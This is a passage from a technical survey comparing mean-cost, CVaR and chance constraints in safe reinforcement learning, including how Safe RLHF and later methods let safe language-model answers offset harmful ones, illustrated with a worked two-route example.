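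Keeping the worst costs under the limit can also reduce reward. In a simulated building with random power cuts, the limit on temperature deviations was 720. SAC-Lagrangian got a reward of −606 with a mean cost of 773. ORAC brought the average of the worst 5% of costs down to 703, but its reward was only −1,299.

### Small violations that add up

Costs in these tasks are yes-or-no signals, so no single step can be a catastrophe. A tail cost of 204 means that the agent committed about 200 violations in a typical bad episode. Tetteh and Fleming plotted cost over time and found that it accumulated over a large part of the run in the worst navigation episodes. A monitoring system has plenty of time to intervene when a robot spends 200 steps in a hazard, but not when a single step has a cost of 10,000.

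The measurements are also rough. Each tail estimate averages ten episodes, and most results come from three seeds. The tests used each policy's average action, not the random actions it took during training. If a policy relies on randomness to meet its budget, both its mean cost and its tail cost may change when the randomness is removed.

Many papers still report only the mean cost. Keswani and colleagues trained their method to limit the average cost of the worst half of episodes, but their main results give only mean costs. Their mean on PointGoal1 was 16.9, so the $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ could be anywhere from 16.9 to 169.

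Hou and colleagues come closest to an independent check of Tetteh and Fleming's results. They trained seven methods on three navigation and two locomotion tasks, with five seeds each, and measured CVaR for all of them. But they replaced the built-in costs with a small cost for large actions and an occasional fixed spike, designed so that a policy could meet the mean budget and still have a large tail. No other method had both a higher return and a lower tail cost than theirs on any task. Because the costs differed, their results neither confirm nor contradict the size of the tails that Tetteh and Fleming found.

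Researchers also disagree about whether the size of an overrun should matter. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's distribution of episode costs with a reference distribution that the designer considers safe. If the two differ too much, the agent ignores reward and only reduces cost until they match again. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues report fewer and less severe violations during training. But their comparison replaces every episode cost above the budget with the budget itself, because they consider whether a violation occurs more important than its size. With a budget of 25, an episode with 26 unsafe steps is treated the same as one with 500.

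## Language models trained on an average harm limit

When a language model is trained with Safe RLHF, a very safe answer has a negative cost, which cancels part of the cost of a harmful answer given to someone else. By contrast, an episode in which a simulated robot never speeds has a cost of zero, so it can offset a bad episode only by adding nothing to the total.

### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

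Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy, and an episode is one prompt and one answer.

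A single score works badly when helpfulness and safety conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer follows the instruction better, but a refusal is safer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked annotators to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The annotators also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, and an answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violations. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels.

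The labels determine where zero lies on the cost scale. If the cost model gives an answer the score $C$, then

$$\sigma(C) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-C}}$$

is the estimated probability that the answer is more harmful than one on the borderline between safe and unsafe. A positive cost means that the answer is probably unsafe, and a negative cost means that it is probably safe.

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost over prompts and answers instead. This limit has the same form as the reward objective, and the usual multiplier method applies, with $\lambda$ adjusted according to a moving average of the cost scores. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

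There is a good case for limiting average harm, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to most of the astronomical number of answers it can produce, so a literal limit on every answer might rule out every usable policy. Developers can also estimate an average from a sample during training. The method worked fairly well for Dai and colleagues, who started from Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. Before the second and third rounds of training, they looked for new prompts that produced harmful answers. The share of answers that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

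### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give an example with two prompts. The answer to the first has a cost of −10, and the answer to the second a cost of 5. The average of −2.5 meets a limit of 0, although the second answer is unsafe. They use the term "safety compensation" for the way the negative costs of safe answers offset the positive costs of unsafe ones.

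The formula for $\sigma(C)$ shows what the safe answer contributes:

| | First answer | Second answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | −10 | 5 | −2.5 |
| Estimated probability that it is unsafe | 0.005% | 99.3% | 49.7% |
| Cost, with negative values set to 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

An answer with a cost of −5 has only a 0.7% probability of being unsafe. Lowering its cost to −10 reduces that probability by less than 0.7 percentage points, yet the change is enough to offset an answer that is almost certainly harmful. The lower cost mostly reflects a more confident classification of an answer that was already likely to be safe, which does nothing for the person who receives the harmful answer.

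Markov's bound, which is weaker when costs can be negative, gives little protection here. Dai and colleagues describe their margin below zero as a way to control the probability of harm. If no answer can score below −20, adding 20 to every cost makes the costs non-negative, and the bound becomes

$$\mathbb{P}(C \ge 0) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]+20}{20}.$$

A limit of 0 on the mean cost gives a bound of 100% on the share of unsafe answers, which rules out nothing. A limit of −3 still allows up to 85% of answers to be unsafe, and guaranteeing at most 5% would take a limit of −19. Negative costs on most answers also let rare answers have much higher costs. With a limit of 0, if 99% of answers have a cost of −10, the other 1% can average 990.

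### The share of answers over the limit

Peng and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with SACPO, which trains a model for helpfulness and safety in separate steps, and with their own method, rectified policy optimization (RePO). They tested all three on Alpaca-7B and the newer Llama3.2-3B, with a cost limit of 0.

| Model and method | Change in mean reward | Mean cost | Answers within the limit | Answers GPT-4 judged safe |
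|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before safety training | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B, SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
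| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Safe RLHF kept the average harm score well below the limit of zero on both models, but more than 9% of Alpaca's answers and 23% of Llama's scored above it. On Alpaca, the harmful answers could have scored about 133 points higher on average before the mean across all answers reached the limit.

Unlike the agent in the two-route problem, which used up its allowance, these models ended far below the limit and lost some reward. One likely reason on Llama is that the settings kept $\lambda$ at 1 or above, so the penalty continued after the mean had met the limit. Under that penalty, lowering a safe answer's score from −5 to −10 counts as much as lowering a harmful one's from 5 to 0. Training can therefore keep making safe answers safer and somewhat less helpful while many harmful answers remain.

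Another of their experiments tests compensation more directly. They selected training prompts on which Alpaca-7B already had an average cost below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with a limit on the average cost improved safety only a little further, and about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe near the end, compared with only a few under RePO. They ran each method five times with different seeds.

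### Penalising only positive costs

RePO sets negative costs to zero before averaging. In the two-prompt example the average is then 2.5 instead of −2.5, so the safe answer no longer hides the harmful one. The method works as follows:

1. Generate answers to a batch of prompts and score each for reward and cost.
2. For answers with a cost of at most zero, update the model only towards higher reward.
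3. For the other answers, update it towards higher reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.
4. Raise $\lambda$ in proportion to the average positive cost of the batch, up to a fixed maximum.

Under RePO, a safe answer gains nothing from becoming even safer, which may be why the method raised mean reward on both models. It also brought the share of answers within the harm limit to 96.08% on Alpaca and 91.46% on Llama.

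Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of this one change, but other things differed too. On Alpaca, they used a model that Dai and colleagues had released, and on Llama, their learning rate for RePO was 2.5 times the one for Safe RLHF. These differences may explain part of the improvement.

They also prove that their penalty is equivalent to a limit on every answer if $\lambda$ can grow without bound. Paternain and colleagues' result that there is no duality gap doesn't apply, because it requires a policy that satisfies the constraint with room to spare, and an average of positive costs can't be below zero. In the experiments, $\lambda$ stopped at 15 on Alpaca and 80 on Llama.

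With any finite $\lambda$, the objective is still an average. A harmful answer with cost $C$ improves the objective if its reward exceeds that of the best safe answer by more than $\lambda C$, no matter how rare the prompt is.

Rare harm also raises $\lambda$ slowly. With the Alpaca settings, one answer with a cost of 20 in a batch of 128 raises it by about 0.016. If such an answer came up once in 10,000 and the model did no other harm, it would take about nine million answers for $\lambda$ to rise from 1 to 15. However, $\lambda$ never falls, so batches without harm don't undo the increase the way they do with an ordinary multiplier.

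### Later methods that still limit the mean

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test before release. Training limits the mean cost plus a multiple of the cost's standard deviation, which is stricter than limiting the mean alone. The trained model then answers prompts not used in training, and the method uses those answers to calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's mean cost. If the bound is above the limit on mean cost, the method returns no model.

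The method guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that it does not return a model whose true mean cost exceeds the limit. This probability is over the random sampling of the data, so the guarantee does not cover individual answers. If half of a model's answers have a cost of −10 and the other half have a cost of 5, its mean cost is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5. With 4,000 test prompts, the 90% upper bound on its mean cost is about −2.35, so the model passes even though half its answers are unsafe.

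The test also assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation if a few rare answers have enormous costs. It assumes too that users send the same kinds of prompts as the test contains. It is also unclear what the limit means, because this cost model learns only from rankings. A ranking depends on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the ranking. Without the safety labels, training doesn't set zero as the border between safe and unsafe.

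In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and $\delta = 0.1$, the high-confidence method never returned a model with a mean above the limit, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. In single runs on Llama3.2-3B, both the high-confidence method and Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 on the mean, but only the high-confidence method met −9 and −12.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, apply a fixed penalty whenever the mean cost exceeds its limit. They state that this enforces safety on average, not for each answer, and argue that a worst-case limit on every answer would make training brittle. Their cost model is a classifier trained on safe and unsafe labels that gives scores between 0 and 1. This range does more than the penalty to keep safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones. The two answers in Peng and colleagues' example would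 score close to 0 and 1, for an average of about one half. A limit of 0.05 on that average would limit unsafe answers to about 5%, provided the classifier is accurate and its scores are close to 0 or 1.

Some methods that leave the language model unchanged also still use the mean limit. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) generate several answers to a prompt and choose the one with the highest reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. They set $\lambda$ using a small sample of prompts. Raising $\lambda$ never increases the expected cost, so a simple search finds the value that brings the mean to the limit. The same value applies to every prompt, and the method still chooses a harmful answer if its reward is high enough.

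### Limits on the whole distribution

RAD (risk-sensitive alignment via dominance) compares the full distribution of a model's costs with that of a reference model, usually the model before safety training. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a strict requirement called first-order stochastic dominance, under which the new model must be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost level. This would prevent the new model from making most answers safer but a few much worse.

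The constraint they train on is looser. Let $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ and $Q_\pi(q)$ be the costs that a share $q$ of the reference model's and the new model's answers do not exceed. RAD adds up the reductions in cost across all $q$, ignores any increases, and requires the total to be at least $\kappa$:

$$\int_0^1 \max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q),\,0\big)\,dq \ \ge\ \kappa.$$

Suppose 90% of the reference model's answers cost 0 and the rest cost 20, while 99% of the new model's answers cost −10 and the rest cost 1,000. Weighted by probability, the reductions in cost add up to 0.9 × 10 + 0.09 × 30 = 11.7. The worst 1% of answers cost fifty times as much as before, but the constraint doesn't count this increase. The new model would fail a requirement that the increases add up to zero.

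This constraint is weaker than a comparable limit on the mean. If the integral also included the increases, it could only be lower, and it would equal the reference model's mean cost minus the new model's. Any model that lowers the mean cost by at least $\kappa$ therefore satisfies the constraint. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the integral does not by itself establish dominance.

RAD can also give more weight to the highest-cost answers, so that it targets measures such as CVaR. But the same problem remains if cost increases don't count. With all the weight on the worst tenth, the weighted reduction in the example is 27, while $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ rises from 20 to 91. Training may still lower costs across the whole distribution. In the reported experiments, RAD gave less harmful answers than Safe RLHF, including on a separate set of test prompts, with competitive helpfulness.

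Other methods apply CVaR to reward, maximising the average reward of the worst answers. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its method reduces toxic text more than standard RLHF does, but makes the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same measure. These methods have no separate harm limit, so they reduce harm only if harmful answers receive low rewards.

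Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the share of safety examples on which a model gets worse when a developer trains it for a new task. Such training can weaken a model's refusals even if the new data are harmless. They measure how much the new training lowers the log-probability the model assigns to each of 5,000 safe answers. They call this drop $\Delta$ and aim for at most 5% of the answers to have a $\Delta$ above 0.1.

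A count of examples over a threshold changes in jumps, so training can't follow its slope. They replace it with a ramp that is never below the count. With their settings, each example contributes

$$\max\big(1+10(\Delta-0.1),\,0\big) = \max(10\Delta,\,0),$$

and the average contribution must be at most 0.05. The average of the positive values of $\Delta$ must therefore be at most 0.005. This is again a limit on an average of positive parts, as in RePO, but it is tight enough for Markov's inequality to guarantee the chance constraint, since 0.005/0.1 = 5%. The guarantee covers the safety examples only, and estimates from small batches can still let training exceed the limit.

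The paper tests the method on Qwen 3.5 models with four and nine billion parameters and on Llama 3.1 8B. The test was severe because half of the examples for the new task were harmful. The paper reports consistently better results than earlier defences.

### Small models, learned scores and common failures

The models in the Safe RLHF, RePO, high-confidence and chance-constraint experiments had between 1.5 billion and 9 billion parameters. Alpaca-7B dates from 2023 and initially gave unsafe answers to about half of the prompts. A model that initially gives far fewer harmful answers could respond differently to each kind of limit.

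The measured costs also come from a learned model that makes mistakes. Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model gave an unsafe score to a refusal that called the request "dangerous and unethical", apparently because of those words. They also explain how ranking can override the safety labels. Five answers to one prompt have five labels but ten pairwise comparisons, and a comparison between two safe answers pushes the less safe one towards a positive (unsafe) cost.

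Peng and colleagues used the same cost model for training and for measuring the share of answers within the limit. The model came from Dai and colleagues' first round, and they reported that it classified 95.62% of test answers correctly. Its error rate of 4.4% is higher than the 3.9% of RePO's Alpaca answers that it scored as over the limit. GPT-4 rated only 72% of RePO's answers safe, but mostly on other prompts that were designed to provoke harm. On Alpaca, GPT-4 also rated SACPO safer than Safe RLHF, while the cost model ranked Safe RLHF safer. RePO came first under both measures, so its advantage is better supported than any particular percentage.

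The failures were also common, at 9% or 23% of answers under Safe RLHF. None of the experiments tested whether limiting the mean cost, positive costs or the whole cost distribution would reduce severe harm that occurs once in a million prompts.

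## The two-route problem under probability and tail constraints

In the two-route problem, we can calculate exactly how much rare, severe harm each kind of limit permits. The safe route earns 10 at no cost, and the risky route earns 12 but incurs a cost of 10,000 on one trip in 200. Under an expected-cost budget of 25, the best policy takes each route half the time, so 0.25% of its trips end in catastrophe.

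### The tail average of the half-and-half policy

In a million episodes, this policy causes about 2,500 catastrophes. The worst 10% of episodes therefore consist of 2,500 that cost 10,000 and 97,500 that cost nothing, for an average of 250. A smaller $\alpha$ leaves out more of the harmless episodes:

| $\alpha$ | Worst episodes per million | Catastrophes among them | $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
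| 0.1 | 100,000 | 2,500 | 250 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

A CVaR limit of 25 rejects the policy at all three values of $\alpha$.

The same figures follow from the minimisation formula for CVaR. Let a catastrophe have probability $q$ and cost $M$, and let every other episode cost nothing. For $\nu$ between 0 and $M$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\nu + \frac{q}{\alpha}(M-\nu) = \frac{qM}{\alpha} + \nu\Big(1-\frac{q}{\alpha}\Big).$$

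If the catastrophe is rarer than $\alpha$, this expression rises with $\nu$, so the minimum is at $\nu = 0$. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{qM}{\alpha} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}.$$

If the catastrophe is more common than $\alpha$, the expression falls with $\nu$, the minimum is at $\nu = M$, and the CVaR is simply $M$. (Values of $\nu$ outside this range give larger results.)

The first case doesn't require all catastrophes to cost the same. Whenever at most a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes have any cost, the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes contains all of the cost, and CVaR is the mean divided by $\alpha$. A CVaR limit of 25 at $\alpha = 0.1$ is then equivalent to a mean budget of 2.5. In the two-route problem, that budget still permits a catastrophe with probability 0.00025, down from 0.0025.

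The two constraints differ once ordinary episodes have costs too. Suppose every episode without a catastrophe costs 20, for example because a robot speeds for 20 steps on each trip. No policy can then meet a mean budget of 2.5. The CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is $20 + q(M-20)/0.1$, so a limit of 25 permits the routine speeding and about 50 catastrophes per million episodes. A mean budget of 25 would permit about 500. CVaR counts the routine cost once, as the mean does, but gives the excess cost of a catastrophe, $M-20$, ten times as much weight.

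### A limit on how often the cost exceeds 25

If the chance constraint $\mathbb{P}(C > 25) \le 0.001$ replaces the budget, the half-and-half policy is not allowed, because its cost exceeds 25 with probability 0.0025. The best permitted policy takes the risky route on 20% of trips and earns 10.4.

If the catastrophe's cost were 1,000,000 instead of 10,000, this policy would still satisfy the chance constraint, although its expected cost would be 1,000. Under the expected-cost budget, the permitted probability would fall from 0.0025 to 0.000025. The table gives the permitted probabilities as catastrophes per million episodes.

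| Limit | Catastrophe costs 10,000 | Catastrophe costs 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 25$ | 2,500 | 25 |
| $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1} \le 25$ | 250 | 2.5 |
| $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.01} \le 25$ | 25 | 0.25 |
| $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.001} \le 25$ | 2.5 | 0.025 |
| $\mathbb{P}(C > 25) \le 0.001$ | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The chance constraint is stricter than the mean budget for the smaller catastrophe and 40 times looser for the larger one. It also depends heavily on the probability limit the designer chooses. With a limit of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the agent could take the risky route every time.

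A CVaR limit always implies the chance constraint with the same $\alpha$ and threshold. For example, every tail-safe robot had to keep more than 90% of its episodes within the budget. Designers therefore sometimes use CVaR as a convenient substitute for a chance constraint, but it can be much stricter. At $\alpha = 0.001$ and a cost of 10,000, the CVaR limit permits 2.5 catastrophes per million episodes, while the chance constraint permits 1,000.

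In an experiment by Chow and colleagues, an agent trained under a chance constraint met it but had a worse tail than an agent trained with no risk limit. The agents decided when to buy goods whose price kept doubling or halving, and the constraint allowed the total cost to reach 3 in at most 5% of episodes. The constrained agent met this easily, with a 95th percentile cost of 2.3, but its worst 5% of episodes cost 4.0 on average, compared with 3.3 for the corresponding agent that only minimised its mean cost. With a different training algorithm, the chance constraint instead reduced the average of the worst 5% from 4.5 to 2.1.

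### Training with a CVaR limit

The method that Chow and colleagues developed for CVaR adds one step to the usual multiplier method, because training also has to find $\nu$. For a problem that maximises reward, it works like this:

1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy and record each episode's cost.
2. Raise $\nu$ if more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the episodes cost at least $\nu$, and lower it if fewer do. This moves $\nu$ towards the cost that separates the worst fraction from the rest.
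3. Change the policy to increase the average of $R - \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\max(C-\nu,\,0)$.
4. Raise $\lambda$ if $\nu$ plus the average of $\frac{1}{\alpha}\max(C-\nu,0)$ exceeds the limit, and lower it otherwise.

The step sizes make $\nu$ change fastest and $\lambda$ slowest. For a chance constraint, the method drops $\nu$ and applies a fixed penalty of $\lambda$ if the episode cost reaches the threshold. Once an agent is over the threshold, a catastrophe adds no further penalty.

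With $\alpha = 0.1$, fewer than 10% of episodes in the two-route problem have any cost, so $\nu$ settles near zero. The policy update then subtracts $10\lambda C$ from the reward, just as the ordinary multiplier method would if every cost were ten times larger.

At $\alpha = 0.001$, training can get stuck. Suppose the agent starts by taking the risky route every time. Catastrophes occur in 0.5% of episodes, more than the 0.1% in the tail, so $\nu$ rises to 10,000. The excess $\max(C-\nu,0)$ is then zero even in a catastrophe, and the agent has no incentive to avoid one. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help because it multiplies zero. The CVaR stays at 10,000 until the agent takes the risky route in fewer than 20% of episodes, so small reductions in risk don't lower it. The method's convergence proof guarantees only a locally optimal policy.

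The multiplier also loses the exactness it had under an expected-cost budget. The best policy under $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.001} \le 25$ takes the risky route on 0.05% of trips and earns 10.001. The best bound from any multiplier is 10.005, at $\lambda = 0.0002$, and the policies that reach it take either the safe route every time or the risky route every time. This duality gap is absent at $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$ because CVaR is then proportional to the mean.

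In the buying experiment, Chow and colleagues set a limit of 3 on the CVaR, the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes, and used 500,000 simulated episodes per update. Their method reduced the CVaR from 4.46 to 2.00 but raised the mean cost from 1.18 to 2.00. The resulting policy was more cautious than the limit required, which they attribute to a local optimum. They suggest mixing it with the risk-neutral policy until the CVaR reaches the limit.

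The CVaR of a mixture isn't the weighted average of the two routes' CVaRs, so averaging can give the wrong mixture. At $\alpha = 0.001$, the safe route has a CVaR of 0 and the risky route has one of 10,000. Averaging would allow 0.25% of trips to take the risky route under a limit of 25, but the CVaR of that mixture is 125.

The navigation method of He and colleagues adjusts $\nu$ in a similar way, but its multiplier update adds $\nu$ to the mean cost of all episodes, whereas the CVaR formula adds it to the average excess divided by $\alpha$. For the half-and-half policy at $\alpha = 0.1$, $\nu$ is close to zero and the mean is 25, so a limit of 25 would leave $\lambda$ unchanged even though the CVaR is 250. The policy update does penalise the upper part of the predicted cost distribution, which may compensate in tasks where costs are small and frequent.

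### A constraint based on the mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, train for a chance constraint without counting how often episodes exceed the threshold. They use Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a high cost for any distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If $\mu$ is below the threshold $k$, then

$$\mathbb{P}(C > k) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(k-\mu)^2}.$$

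Keeping the right-hand side below $\delta$ guarantees that the chance constraint holds. The method learns the variance by including the accumulated cost in the agent's state. It also limits the size of each policy update so that no single update can violate the constraint by much.

The advantage of using the mean and variance is that every episode with a cost above zero provides information. Among $N$ episodes, only about $pN$ inform an estimate of the violation probability $p$, and about $\alpha N$ inform a CVaR estimate. If nearly all episodes have some cost, a batch of 1,000 contains nearly 1,000 useful episodes for estimating the mean and variance, compared with one for a CVaR estimate at $\alpha = 0.001$.

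Tangri and Calliess tested the method with a permitted violation probability of 2%. EcoAnt is a walking robot with a limited battery, PointGoal is a navigation task, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy tiles to avoid. The table gives the average violation probability for 30 seeds over the second half of training, with the return in brackets.

| Task | Counting violations | CVaR limit | Cantelli limit |
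|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 3.0% (203) | 3.8% (123) | 0.2% (81) |
| PointGoal | 6.0% (12.1) | 1.5% (6.4) | 1.1% (4.0) |
| IcyLake | 4.1% (0.96) | 2.0% (0.93) | 1.6% (0.67) |

Only the Cantelli limit kept the average below 2% on all three tasks, and it had the lowest return on each. On PointGoal it was no more reliable than the CVaR limit, since 87% of seeds met the target with either one.

Some of this caution is unavoidable because the inequality has to hold for every distribution. Assuming a normal distribution, as WCSAC does, would be far less cautious, but it would have underestimated the violation rate of the trained EcoAnt policies by a factor of about two million.

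In the two-route problem, the inequality is far stricter than the chance constraint it replaces. With $k = 25$ and $\delta = 0.001$, it permits a catastrophe of cost $M$ with a probability of roughly $\delta(k/M)^2$. For a cost of 10,000, that is one episode in 160 million, whereas the chance constraint permits one in 1,000. If the catastrophe cost 100 times as much, the permitted probability would fall by a factor of 10,000.

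But the sampling advantage disappears here because only catastrophic episodes have a cost. In a batch without a catastrophe, the mean and variance of the cost are both zero, so the estimated constraint is satisfied whatever the true risk. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that their method needs frequent costs to be stable.

### How many episodes the limits require

At $\alpha = 0.001$, a sample needs about 10,000 episodes to contain ten from the tail. With 1,000 episodes, the CVaR estimate is the cost of the worst one. For the half-and-half policy, that estimate is zero in the 8% of samples that contain no catastrophe and 10,000 in the rest.

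Choosing a larger $\alpha$ helps less than it seems to. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the tail of a 10,000-episode sample contains 1,000 episodes, but under the half-and-half policy only about 25 of them have any cost. A policy that just meets the CVaR limit averages 2.5 catastrophes per 10,000 episodes, so observing ten would take about 40,000 episodes. It would take about 4,000 for a policy that just meets the mean budget and 10,000 for one that just meets the chance constraint.

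If the catastrophe had a cost of 1,000,000, these numbers would rise to four million for the CVaR limit and 400,000 for the mean budget, because both would allow fewer catastrophes. The chance constraint would still need only 10,000, because it does not depend on the size of the harm. Even ten catastrophes give only a rough estimate of their probability, with a standard error of about a third of the estimate.

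SteinGate, a method from Chemingui and colleagues, works with far fewer episodes. It compares capped episode costs with a safe reference distribution, and adds a penalty if more episodes reach the cap than in the reference or if fewer have zero cost. It also measures how much the costs between zero and the cap differ from the reference.

In one navigation task, SteinGate kept costs under control whether it used 8, 16 or 32 episode costs per update. In another, it kept 98.7% of episodes within a budget of 25 during the last fifth of training, and those episodes had an average return of 9.8. With CPO, which limits the mean cost, only 26% stayed within the budget, with an average return of 19.2. Gao and colleagues' extreme-value method matched SteinGate's safety but had an average return of only 3.7. The comparison counts violations and doesn't show how large they were.

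Small batches work when warning signs are common, but in the two-route problem they are rare. With 32 episodes per batch, 92% of batches from the half-and-half policy would contain no catastrophe, as would 85% from a policy that always took the risky route. SteinGate applies no penalty when every cost in a batch is zero, so it would let the agent maximise reward. When a catastrophe did appear, the cap would reduce its cost from 10,000 to 25.

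### The part of the risk that each limit controls

An expected-cost budget limits the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by its cost, so a policy can risk a costlier catastrophe if that catastrophe is less likely. A chance constraint limits how often the cost crosses one threshold. Chow and colleagues consider it particularly useful when there is a well-defined failure, such as a collision. It fits best when all costs beyond the threshold are about equally bad.

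The effect of a CVaR limit depends on whether the probability of the catastrophe is below $\alpha$. If it is, and other costs are zero, the limit caps the catastrophe's probability times its cost, as a mean budget does, but at a lower value. If the probability is above $\alpha$, CVaR depends only on the catastrophe's cost, and reducing the probability has no effect until it falls below $\alpha$.

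A designer can also impose several limits at once. With a mean budget of 25 and a chance constraint of 0.001, the chance constraint is stricter for catastrophes that cost less than 25,000, and the mean budget is stricter for those that cost more. Together they would permit 1,000 catastrophes per million episodes if each cost 10,000, and 25 per million if each cost 1,000,000.
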